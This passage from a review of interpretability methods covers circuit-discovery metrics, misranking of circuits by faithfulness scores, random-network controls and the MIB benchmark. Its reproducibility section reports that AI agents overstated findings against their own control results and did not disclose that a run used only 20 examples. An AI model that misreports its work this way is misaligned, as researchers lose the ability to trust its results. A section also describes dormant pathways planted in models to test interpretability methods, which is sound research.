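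Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences between circuits matter. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits for the same task, continuing a repeated sequence, but varied the tokens in the prompts. Four sets of prompts used tokens from different frequency bands of the training data, from rare to common, and a fifth sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran the search three times for each set on each of the five models.

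The circuits looked specialised because different bands produced different edges and rare tokens produced larger circuits. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

Running every circuit on every band did not reliably support this conclusion. Edges that ACDC had found for only one band also helped on the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable between bands. In a smaller test on subject-verb agreement, the edges again differed but transferred broadly.

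Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules: copying a token from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablation had confirmed that the rules used different groups of components, and the same tests detected the difference. On the original task, the tests had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so a smaller specialisation could have gone undetected.

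Within those limits, the different edge sets behave as one mechanism. The best evidence is that the edges they share account for nearly all of the circuits' performance without the edges that differ. However, the result only covers connections between whole components, and the tests wouldn't detect specialisation at particular token positions or inside a component. Most of the Llama circuits above also still reproduce their model's behaviour poorly.

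Equal scores alone would be weaker evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, works through an example much like the earlier OR circuit, with A and B each copying the input. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce the model perfectly. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they're the same size.

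Another intervention shows what each circuit leaves out. If the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but a circuit with only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the model's response to every such intervention. The original test shows only that either path is enough, so reporting only A as the circuit overstates the result.

### Random networks and random components

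Repeating an experiment won't reveal that a method produces convincing results whatever it is applied to. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 demonstration of this problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses to the emotions shown. They had tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

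A patching sweep can produce false positives in the same way. If the effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small were normally distributed noise, a threshold of two standard deviations would still flag six or seven heads.

A more demanding control runs the entire method on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If $T$ is the score that the method produces and $B$ the number of random networks, then

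$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_{\text{random}} \geq T_{\text{observed}}}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often an untrained network would do at least as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test not to patching but to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words themselves carry sentiment, and a random network preserves enough of that information for a probe to find it.

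Normalised patching scores are harder to use with random networks. An untrained network gives "Mary" and "John" almost equal logits, so calculating the score would mean dividing by a number close to zero. Comparing effects in logits avoids the division. Other controls, which reset only one block of the network or use a partly trained version of it, test narrower claims. Resetting one block, for example, tests whether a result depends on what that block learned.

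Using random components from the same trained model as a control takes less compute. Xu (2026) did this in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* to test groups of heads that tended to attend to the same inputs. Xu ablated the heads rather than patching them, setting their outputs to zero, and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size.

One group of nine heads in Pythia 1B gave strikingly different results on 2,000 natural text examples, depending on the metric:

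| Metric | Before ablation | After ablation | Distance from the average control, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5.955 | 6.005 | +1.95 |
| Accuracy | 27.9% | 21.1% | −9.9 |
| Logit of the correct token | 12.19 | 9.19 | −52.5 |

The loss here is the negative log probability of the correct token. The group's effect on the loss is hardly distinguishable from that of random heads, but its effect on the correct token's logit looks overwhelming. Xu concludes that the heads perform a specific computation that later parts of the model partly reconstruct.

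A shared fall in the logits is a simpler explanation for most of the gap. The loss is the logarithm of the softmax sum over the vocabulary minus the correct token's logit. That logit fell by 3.00 on average, but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the logarithm must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of the competing tokens therefore fell almost as much as the correct token's. Lowering every logit by the same amount does not change the probabilities, so most of the result at −52.5 standard deviations probably reflects a change that does not affect the output. A logit difference would have cancelled the shared fall. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the heads matter.

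The number of standard deviations also depends on how similar the controls are. In OLMo 1B, ablating one group of heads raised the loss on synthetic text by 1.85, which was 1.83 standard deviations above its controls. Ablating another group raised the loss on natural text by 1.44, which was 36.4 standard deviations above its controls because those controls differed so little from each other. Xu warns against interpreting the 36.4 as a stronger effect.

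Five controls are too few to support such extreme statements. If the formula for random networks is applied to random groups of heads instead, the smallest possible p-value with five controls is 1/6, or about 0.17, whether the result is 2 or 50 standard deviations from the controls.

Having a larger effect than a control doesn't make a group of components a circuit either. Xu found another group in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The pattern that led Xu to this group was about three standard deviations stronger than in random divisions of the data. But ablating these heads improved the model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.65 on the inputs where Xu had found the pattern and by 1.25 on the others. Ablating random heads also lowered the loss, but by much less.

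### Repeating the experiment on other models

Testing many prompts makes a claim about GPT-2 small more certain, but a claim about language models in general would still rest on one model. Results can differ a lot between models, as shown above. In the bootstrap experiment, the IOI circuits were much less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, while instruction tuning made little further difference. Xu's procedure found damaging groups of heads in both ordinary models but not in OLMoE.

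Some conclusions are more stable than the circuits they are based on. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits had different edges but transferred broadly in all five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to one model size. But the models share an architecture and training data, so they provide weaker evidence than five independently developed models would.

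A circuit may score differently in two models because the models work differently, so a different score in the second model doesn't make the first score wrong. A comparison can show such a difference only if the sampling noise for each model is small. If a circuit scores 85% ± 10 in one model and 75% ± 10 in another, the results are too noisy to show whether the true scores are different or similar.

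### Running published studies again

*The Story is Not the Science* tested whether outsiders could rerun interpretability research, using 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers, including the one for Meng and colleagues' study of factual recall. An automated evaluator based on Claude Code checked each project against a checklist three times, and a human expert used the same checklist.

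More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but a failure didn't necessarily mean that a finding was wrong. Repeating a block of code counted as a failure, for example, and the evaluator and the human experts agreed on that item only 30% to 40% of the time. A project also failed an item if it failed in any of the three checks. More seriously, one human repository lacked the code for two reported experiments, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

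The results on uncertainty are more relevant to comparing scores. The checklist required error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for the main results, and an explanation of what variation these measured. None of the 20 agent projects met this requirement, and six of the ten human repositories did.

Some agents also ignored their own control results. One proposed a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, although ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. Another wrote that its results "strongly supported" an IOI circuit, even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference.

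The evaluator counted a rerun as matching if its results were within 5% of the original. The rerun mentioned earlier that scored better than its original, from a project on predicting acronyms, failed this test because its correlation was 0.72 and the original's was 0.66. The agent had used only the first 20 examples in the original run without saying so, while the rerun used the full dataset. The agent should have disclosed this, but the difference in scores isn't surprising, because an ordinary correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a standard error of about 0.13, twice the size of the difference. A fixed tolerance of 5% is too strict for a sample this small and could be too lenient for one with thousands of prompts.

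## Whether an agreed metric would prefer the better circuit

If every laboratory used the same prompts, intervention, metric, normalisation and averaging, with enough prompts to make sampling noise negligible, their scores would be comparable. But a higher score might still not mean a better circuit. A metric is valid only if it does. Mechanistic Validity, an unsigned website that applies measurement theory to interpretability, points out that an instrument can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. If the agreed metric had this fault, every laboratory would choose the same wrong circuit, and comparing their results wouldn't reveal the mistake.

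In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores misrank circuits. A score misranks two circuits of equal size if it is better for the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

### Two scores for every circuit

Geng and colleagues scored each circuit twice. The first score, $F$, is faithfulness on 100 validation prompts. In the main analysis it is the average KL divergence from the full model with the sign reversed, so higher is better. The second score, $Q$, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts where the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes. (On the greater-than task, $Q$ is instead the share of answers that name a later year.)

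They computed $F$ under resample, mean and zero ablation, but always measured $Q$ under resample ablation, with three different donor prompts supplying the replacement values for each test prompt. If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ the other one, the score misranks the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The two circuits in each pair are the same size, because a smaller circuit might reproduce less of the behaviour simply by containing less of the model.

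Researchers had already found circuits by hand for four of the tasks: IOI, greater-than and acronym completion in GPT-2 small, and docstring completion in a four-layer model without MLPs. Ten more tasks come from InterpBench, a collection of small semi-synthetic transformers whose mechanisms are known.

Geng and colleagues obtained circuits in two ways. First, they edited each known circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others from outside the circuit, making 30 random versions at each step. This involves no search algorithm, so any misranking comes from the scoring. For IOI, it gave 180 circuits and 16,110 pairs. Second, they ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep) and compared the circuits that each method returned for the same task.

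### How often the score chose the worse circuit

Under resample ablation, KL faithfulness gave the worse circuit the better score in 13.2% of circuit pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG on the four pretrained-model tasks. On InterpBench the rates were between 2.5% and 16.2%. In each of these cases the method had found both circuits, and a researcher who trusted the score would have discarded the better one.

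EAP-IG has the highest misranking rate, but its mistakes are not the largest. Its misranked pairs differ by 1.1 percentage points of $Q$ on average, because most of its circuits are good, and they average 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on greater-than. A 98% circuit is harder to tell from a 99% one than from a 60% one, so the misranking rate depends on the circuits being compared as well as on the metric. This is probably also why misranking is more common among discovered circuits than among edited ones, many of which are badly damaged.

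The size of the loss is therefore as important as the rate. These figures, calculated from the counts that Geng and colleagues give for the pretrained-model tasks, are shares of all pairs:

| Circuits | Ablation used for $F$ | Misranked | Misranked with a loss of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited (50,535 pairs) | Resample | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| | Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| | Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% |
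| Discovered (5,316 pairs) | Resample | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| | Mean | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| | Zero | 41.2% | 9.5% |

A clearly wrong choice is rare with resample ablation, at about one pair in 150 for both kinds of circuit, but common with zero ablation. For edited greater-than circuits, the misranking rate rises from 4.4% under resample ablation to 53.4% under zero ablation, which is slightly worse than chance. The average loss in the misranked pairs rises from 1.2 to 25.5 points.

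A metric can also rank the known circuit first and still misrank the alternatives. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues found that KL faithfulness never misranked the known circuit against an edited one, whichever ablation they used. Between pairs of edited circuits, it misranked 4.5% under resample ablation, 9.9% under mean ablation and 18.2% under zero ablation. A test that only checks whether a metric ranks the known circuit first would miss these errors, which matter because researchers studying a new behaviour usually have only imperfect circuits to choose from.

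### Why agreement between metrics is weak evidence

An obvious response is to switch metrics. Geng and colleagues therefore rescored the same circuits with the logit difference and the probability difference (the probability of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones). Misranking rates for the edited circuits on two tasks show that no metric is reliably the safest:

| Task | Metric | Resample | Mean | Zero |
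|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| | Logit difference | 2.9% | 8.3% | 78.7% |
| | Probability difference | 9.8% | 7.8% | 74.4% |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| | Logit difference | 9.2% | 11.1% | 24.6% |
| | Probability difference | 2.7% | 4.7% | 29.7% |

The logit difference is the best of the three metrics on IOI under resample ablation and the worst under zero ablation. Part of the problem may be that Geng and colleagues used the raw difference without comparing it with the full model's. A circuit that overshoots the full model then counts as better than one that matches it, which isn't how most researchers use a faithfulness score.

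Requiring several metrics to agree helps, but not enough. The discovered circuits for the pretrained-model tasks give 15,948 comparisons, counting each pair once per type of ablation. All three metrics ranked the better circuit higher in 5,220 of these and the worse one higher in 1,354. When the metrics agreed and the circuits differed in $Q$, their ranking was correct 79% of the time, compared with about 66% for KL divergence alone.

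If the three metrics made mistakes independently, we would expect about 370 shared mistakes from their individual error rates, but there were 1,354. The excess is unsurprising because all three scores come from the same runs of the same circuits, so anything the ablation distorts in those runs affects every metric. A chance error in $Q$ would also add shared mistakes, because all three metrics would appear wrong together.

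Mechanistic Validity cites a 1959 paper by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske, who argued that instruments for the same property should agree and that instruments for different properties should not. If activation patching and an analysis of the model's weights pick out the same heads for IOI, that is good evidence only if they don't also pick out those heads for every other task. Applying three formulas to one set of outputs doesn't test even the first requirement, because the formulas aren't separate instruments.

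### Whether the "worse" circuit is really worse

The argument depends on $Q$ being a good guide to which circuit is better, and there are three reasons to doubt it.

$Q$ depends only on the top answer, so it can penalise a circuit for a trivial difference. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 99% and 1%. The first circuit has a KL divergence of 0.0008 and the second 1.57, but only the second has the same top answer as the model. By the definition above, KL faithfulness misranks this pair, although most researchers would say that its ranking is correct.

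$Q$ is also noisy. On a task with one-word answers, 100 test prompts with three donors each give 300 answers per circuit, so each answer is worth 0.33 points. The median loss among misranked pairs of discovered circuits under resample ablation is 0.67 points, or two answers. If two equally good circuits differ on exactly two answers, there is a 50% chance that both differences favour the same circuit. Many of the misranked pairs could change order with new test prompts, but the published rates count them all because Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for the main comparisons.

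Geng and colleagues recognise the first problem, but reply that many of the losses are too large to dismiss. For the edited circuits on the pretrained-model tasks, they count 333 misranked pairs under resample ablation with a loss of at least 5 points, or at least 15 answers in 300. Near-ties and chance are much less plausible explanations for gaps of this size. But these pairs come from circuits that the researchers damaged on purpose, and they are a minority of the 2,879 misranked pairs. Among circuits that discovery methods returned, 36 of 959 misranked pairs have a loss this large.

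The remaining doubt is about the ablation used to measure $Q$. Geng and colleagues used resample ablation, so their "better" circuit is the one that does better when the rest of the model carries activations from other prompts. A researcher who measured $Q$ under zero ablation might find that resample ablation gives the wrong order. The high rates for zero ablation may therefore partly reflect that the two interventions measure different things. No measurement is neutral, because running a circuit on its own always requires some decision about the rest of the model.

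The InterpBench tasks partly avoid this problem because their correct circuits are known without measuring $Q$. Under zero ablation, KL faithfulness misranked the known circuit against an edited one in 539 of 1,769 comparisons, with a loss of at least 5 points in 364 of them. The known circuits all have a $Q$ above 97%, so no edited circuit could beat them by 5 points. In all 364 cases, the score therefore ranked a damaged circuit above the true one. Under resample ablation there were 50 misrankings, all with losses below 5 points. This is stronger evidence against zero ablation, but it is not conclusive, because a circuit that is complete under resample ablation may lack something it needs under zero ablation, as the X-Proportion model showed.

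The pairwise rates also don't measure how much harm a bad metric does in practice. Someone with 30 candidate circuits would normally keep the one with the highest score, so the relevant loss is the difference in $Q$ between that circuit and the best of the 30. This could be small even if the metric often puts circuits in the middle of the list in the wrong order.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit leaves the circuit's own components running, but some of their inputs are now replacement values. For example, a name mover head might lose a signal that normally steers its attention and so copy a different name. If two circuits react differently to such changes, the score may favour the one that is less disrupted by the replacement values over the one that better reproduces the model.

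*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that interventions create unusual internal states, and uses a geometric example to explain why. Suppose a model's natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Both source points are natural, but the result lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc, so it never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in real models for three common intervention methods. They stress that a departure can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the direction in which the activation moved.

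To test whether distortion contributes to misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and put back some of the signals that the ablation had replaced. In 53 pairs, both circuits came from a discovery method, and the other 47 each paired a discovered circuit with the task's known circuit. For each prompt, they saved the full model's activations and restored them on a random selection of the excluded connections, leaving both circuits unchanged. They tried ten selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the eligible groups of connections down to 5%. A selection counted as a repair if it made KL faithfulness favour the better circuit on the validation prompts and then on the test prompts.

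A repair was found for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, a selection of the smallest size was enough, and it typically restored 17 connections into a single component. The repairs worked for 49 of the 50 pairs from resample ablation, which suggests that real activations can be disruptive when they come from the wrong prompt.

The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each pair had up to 50 attempts. If every attempt independently had a 6% chance of success, about 95% of the pairs would have at least one success. The confirmation on test prompts shows that the reversals carry over to new prompts, but not that restoration corrects rankings more often than it disturbs them. Testing that would require running the same search on pairs that the score had ranked correctly and counting how many rankings it reversed. Geng and colleagues say that they ran no matched random controls.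 They also chose the 100 pairs to cover all the tasks and to have persistent errors, so 96% doesn't estimate the share of all misrankings that distortion causes.

In the pairs from resample ablation, both $F$ and $Q$ come from runs with the same kind of distortion, so distortion alone can't explain why they disagree. The distortion must affect KL divergence and answer agreement differently, or have different effects on the two sets of prompts. The experiment still supports the more modest claim that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher.

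Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restoring signals isn't a better metric either, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit doesn't compute itself. Their paper dates from October 2026 and doesn't seem to have been independently replicated yet. A useful replication would test new tasks in larger models, use several thousand test prompts, and measure $Q$ under more than one type of ablation.

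### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

Even a perfect measure of $Q$ would only show which circuit better reproduces the model's answers. Geng and colleagues say that a circuit can match those answers without being the mechanism the model uses. Olah (2025) makes the same point in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with sorting algorithms, which work in very different ways but all return the same sorted list.

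Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' answers don't change, but an intervention can activate them by pushing the models' activations outside their normal range. Liu and Chen could tell exactly which interventions had succeeded through a pathway by turning it off and checking whether the answer flipped.

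They looked most closely at distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in activation space so that swapping the model's value along it changes the answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the hidden pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of the successes, provided that they drove individual neurons out of their normal range. DAS had optimised for the expected answer and found the easiest way to produce it. A circuit search guided by a faithfulness score also optimises, so it could in principle exploit the scoring procedure in a similar way.

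Planted pathways show only that this can happen. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the share was about 30% for one task, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information. Their detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures may miss some cases.

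*MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to find circuits, adds three checks against this kind of exploitation. The circuit should contain the components that earlier human analysis found, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should fail. These checks would expose a circuit that earned its score just by being large. They wouldn't settle most of the comparisons above, because two circuits can pass all three and still differ by several points in $Q$.

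### Stating what a score assumes

If no score establishes a mechanism by itself, authors can at least say what else has to be true. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask them to state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. The practice comes from econometrics, where an author who claims that a policy caused an outcome is expected to explain why the data can show it. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions:

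- Circuit completeness: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: patching doesn't activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant.
- Metric sufficiency: the metric captures the property that the claim is about.

A high faithfulness score does not directly measure any of these. In the OR circuit, component A alone can restore the behaviour, although B provides a second pathway. Liu and Chen's hidden pathways violate exclusivity but still produce exactly the expected answers.

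Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, authors should give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumption failed. For the IOI circuit, this would mean listing the assumptions that the 26 heads cover all the relevant pathways, that patching activates no others, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

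The evidence that papers neglect this is suggestive but limited. Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. Eight relied at least partly on a validation score instead. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and only one person coded it. A second audit reports the same absence in 30 papers, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

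Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for testable assumptions. The work on context distortion suggests adding the assumption that the circuit's components respond to the replacement values much as they respond to their normal inputs. An author could test this by scoring the leading candidates under two types of ablation and reporting whether their order changes. Scoring a handful of finished circuits would take little compute compared with the search that found them.

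## What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark standardises

Researchers have to run their experiments under the same conditions to get comparable scores, even if they state every assumption behind them. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, is the fullest attempt to supply such conditions. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model represents a particular variable. Each track has a public leaderboard.

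### The conditions every entry shares

The circuit track has four tasks. Two of them, IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, were already well studied. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because they were less studied. One consists of multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt, such as asking what colour a box is right after stating that it is brown. The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part.

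The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the prompts correctly. This leaves 11 model-task combinations, counting the two parts of ARC separately.

Each prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, which Mueller and colleagues call its counterfactual input. The counterfactual supplies the replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. Its correct answer also serves as the wrong answer in the logit difference, so entrants don't have to pick one. Of the six choices behind a published score, the track leaves little open:

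| Choice | In MIB's circuit track |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Fixed sets, with a fixed counterfactual for each prompt |
| Intervention | Everything outside the circuit takes its value from the counterfactual run |
| Metric | Logit of the correct answer minus logit of the counterfactual's answer |
| Normalisation | Fully ablated model is 0, full model is 1 |
| Averaging | One evaluation procedure for all leaderboard entries |
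| Threshold | Nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model |

Entrants can still choose whether their circuit consists of edges, nodes or individual dimensions of a node's output. To measure the size of all three on the same scale, MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only half of a node's dimensions, each of that node's outgoing edges counts as half an edge.

Entrants find circuits on public training data and tune methods on a public validation set. They can use a public test set for quick experiments, but the leaderboard scores come from a private test set. Entrants upload circuits, or importance scores from which the organisers build circuits, and never see the private prompts. For IOI, these prompts use names and objects that don't occur in the public training or test data, so a circuit that only works for familiar names would lose points.

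The IOI test set has 1,000 private prompts and the multiple-choice test set has 50. If scores vary equally between prompts on both tasks, the sampling error is about 4.5 times as large on the multiple-choice task.

### Two measures of faithfulness

With $m$ for the average logit difference, $C$ for the circuit, $N$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

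This is the earlier score, computed with the ablation baseline. In MIB, it equals the score computed with the corruption baseline because all replacement values come from the counterfactual run.

A single value of $f$ describes one circuit. Most discovery methods, however, rank all the edges, and a researcher can cut the ranking off at any size. Mueller and colleagues therefore plot faithfulness against circuit size $k$, the share of the model's edges in the circuit, and summarise the curve with two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better:

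$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. CPR suits finding the components that perform the task well, and CMD suits replicating the model's behaviour, including its failures.

Suppose two methods each produce circuits at sizes 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They differ only at the middle size, where method A overshoots the full model:

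| | $f$ at 0.1 | $f$ at 0.5 | $f$ at 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

These areas come from the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends. For A's CPR, the area is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.91. For A's CMD, the distances from 1 are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the area is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.17.

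A scores better on CPR and B scores better on CMD. A method that matched the full model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 0.90 over this range, which is lower than A's. If A's extra logit difference comes from leaving out negative heads, a researcher who wants to know how the model works should prefer B.

### What the baselines scored

Mueller and colleagues' main conclusions were that, among the methods they tested, attribution patching with integrated gradients beat the plain version, circuits made of edges beat circuits made of nodes, and replacement values from counterfactual prompts beat the alternatives. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports private test scores that show how far each conclusion depends on the measure.

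The integrated-gradients method EAP-IG can interpolate either the model's inputs or its internal activations. The input variant has a higher CPR than plain EAP on all 11 combinations of model and task. Its CMD, to two decimals, is better on four, worse on three and tied on four.

Edges do much better than nodes on CMD. In the MIB scores for Llama-3.1 that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reproduces, plain EAP averages 0.08, while attribution patching of nodes with integrated gradients averages 0.41. Part of this gap may come from the size rule, which counts all of a node's outgoing edges even if only a few of them matter. On CPR, however, the same node method beats the input variant of EAP-IG by 1.87 to 1.05 on Llama's multiple-choice questions.

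EAP with counterfactual values has a lower CMD than EAP with averages on all 11 combinations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the scores are 0.03 and 0.29. But every circuit in these tables is scored with counterfactual ablation, which gives an advantage to methods that search with the same replacement values. The choice of ablation had a similar effect in the X-Proportion model, where it determined which edges belonged to the correct circuit. The comparison therefore shows that counterfactual values suit this test, but not that they are better in general.

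On IOI in Gemma-2, the input variant of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores can't come from the same set of circuits, because a curve with an average height of 3.2 is on average at least 2.2 away from 1, which would make the CMD at least 2.2.

The two scores must therefore belong to different circuits. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) mention the convention that explains this in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. For CMD, they and Mueller and colleagues rank edges by absolute importance, which keeps edges that work against the right answer. Ranking by signed value would leave those edges out and push the logit difference far above the full model's. So a method can have a good CPR and a good CMD without finding a single circuit that has both.

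### The check against a known circuit

Because nobody knows the true circuits of the four language models, Mueller and colleagues included a fifth model, from InterpBench, whose circuit is known. They score each method on this model by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it.

| Method | AUROC on InterpBench (higher is better) | CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
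|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

All four methods clearly beat guessing, so they recover real structure. But the method with the worst CMD has the second-best AUROC. CMD could be measuring something other than whether a method finds the right edges. The mismatch could also be noise, since the random ranking was 0.06 away from its expected value and most of the gaps between the methods are no larger than that. With one small model, the check can show whether a method works, but it can't distinguish a good method from a slightly better one.

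### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP is a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. Its 2025 shared task invited teams to compete on MIB. Three teams entered a total of eight methods in the circuit track.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two variants of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Their hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores and performed best of the three.

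Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the existing edge scores but changed how a circuit is built from them. Some edges score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so they resampled the training data to identify these edges and dropped them. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with the edges whose scores had the largest absolute values. Finally, they replaced the usual greedy construction with integer linear programming, which searches for the best valid combination of edges.

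The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from the input to the output. Their method isolates the effect of one path, whereas patching an edge affects every path that runs through it.

Few combinations allow a comparison between all three teams. These are private test scores from Arad and colleagues, with CMD before the slash and CPR after it:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
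|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs (baseline) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, activations (baseline) | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | – / 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR in all three columns. The CMD scores are much closer, and the baselines had left little room for improvement. Mondorf and colleagues claim the lowest CMD on the leaderboard, while Arad and colleagues single out the edge selection method for its CMD. Both can cite this table. Edge selection's CMD is 0.01 lower than the hybrid's in each IOI column, but the hybrid has the lower average over the three columns, 0.030 against 0.037. The activation variant of EAP-IG, a baseline, also averages 0.030. Arad and colleagues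 conclude that the best method depends on the metric.

The teams also submitted for different combinations. The hybrid ensemble has scores on three of the 11, and edge selection on nine. On one of those nine, multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, edge selection has a CMD of 0.45, while plain EAP has 0.09. A team that submits only for the combinations it has the money or time to run may never discover a failure like this. Arad and colleagues caution that the missing scores don't necessarily reflect the methods' computing needs, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

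Nikankin and colleagues used the validation set to choose settings for each measure separately. For CPR, they dropped the rule that mixes in edges by absolute value and kept only consistently positive edges. The benchmark permits this, and it is sensible if CPR and CMD represent different aims, but it lets a team do well on both without deciding which kind of circuit it is looking for.

### How researchers have used MIB since

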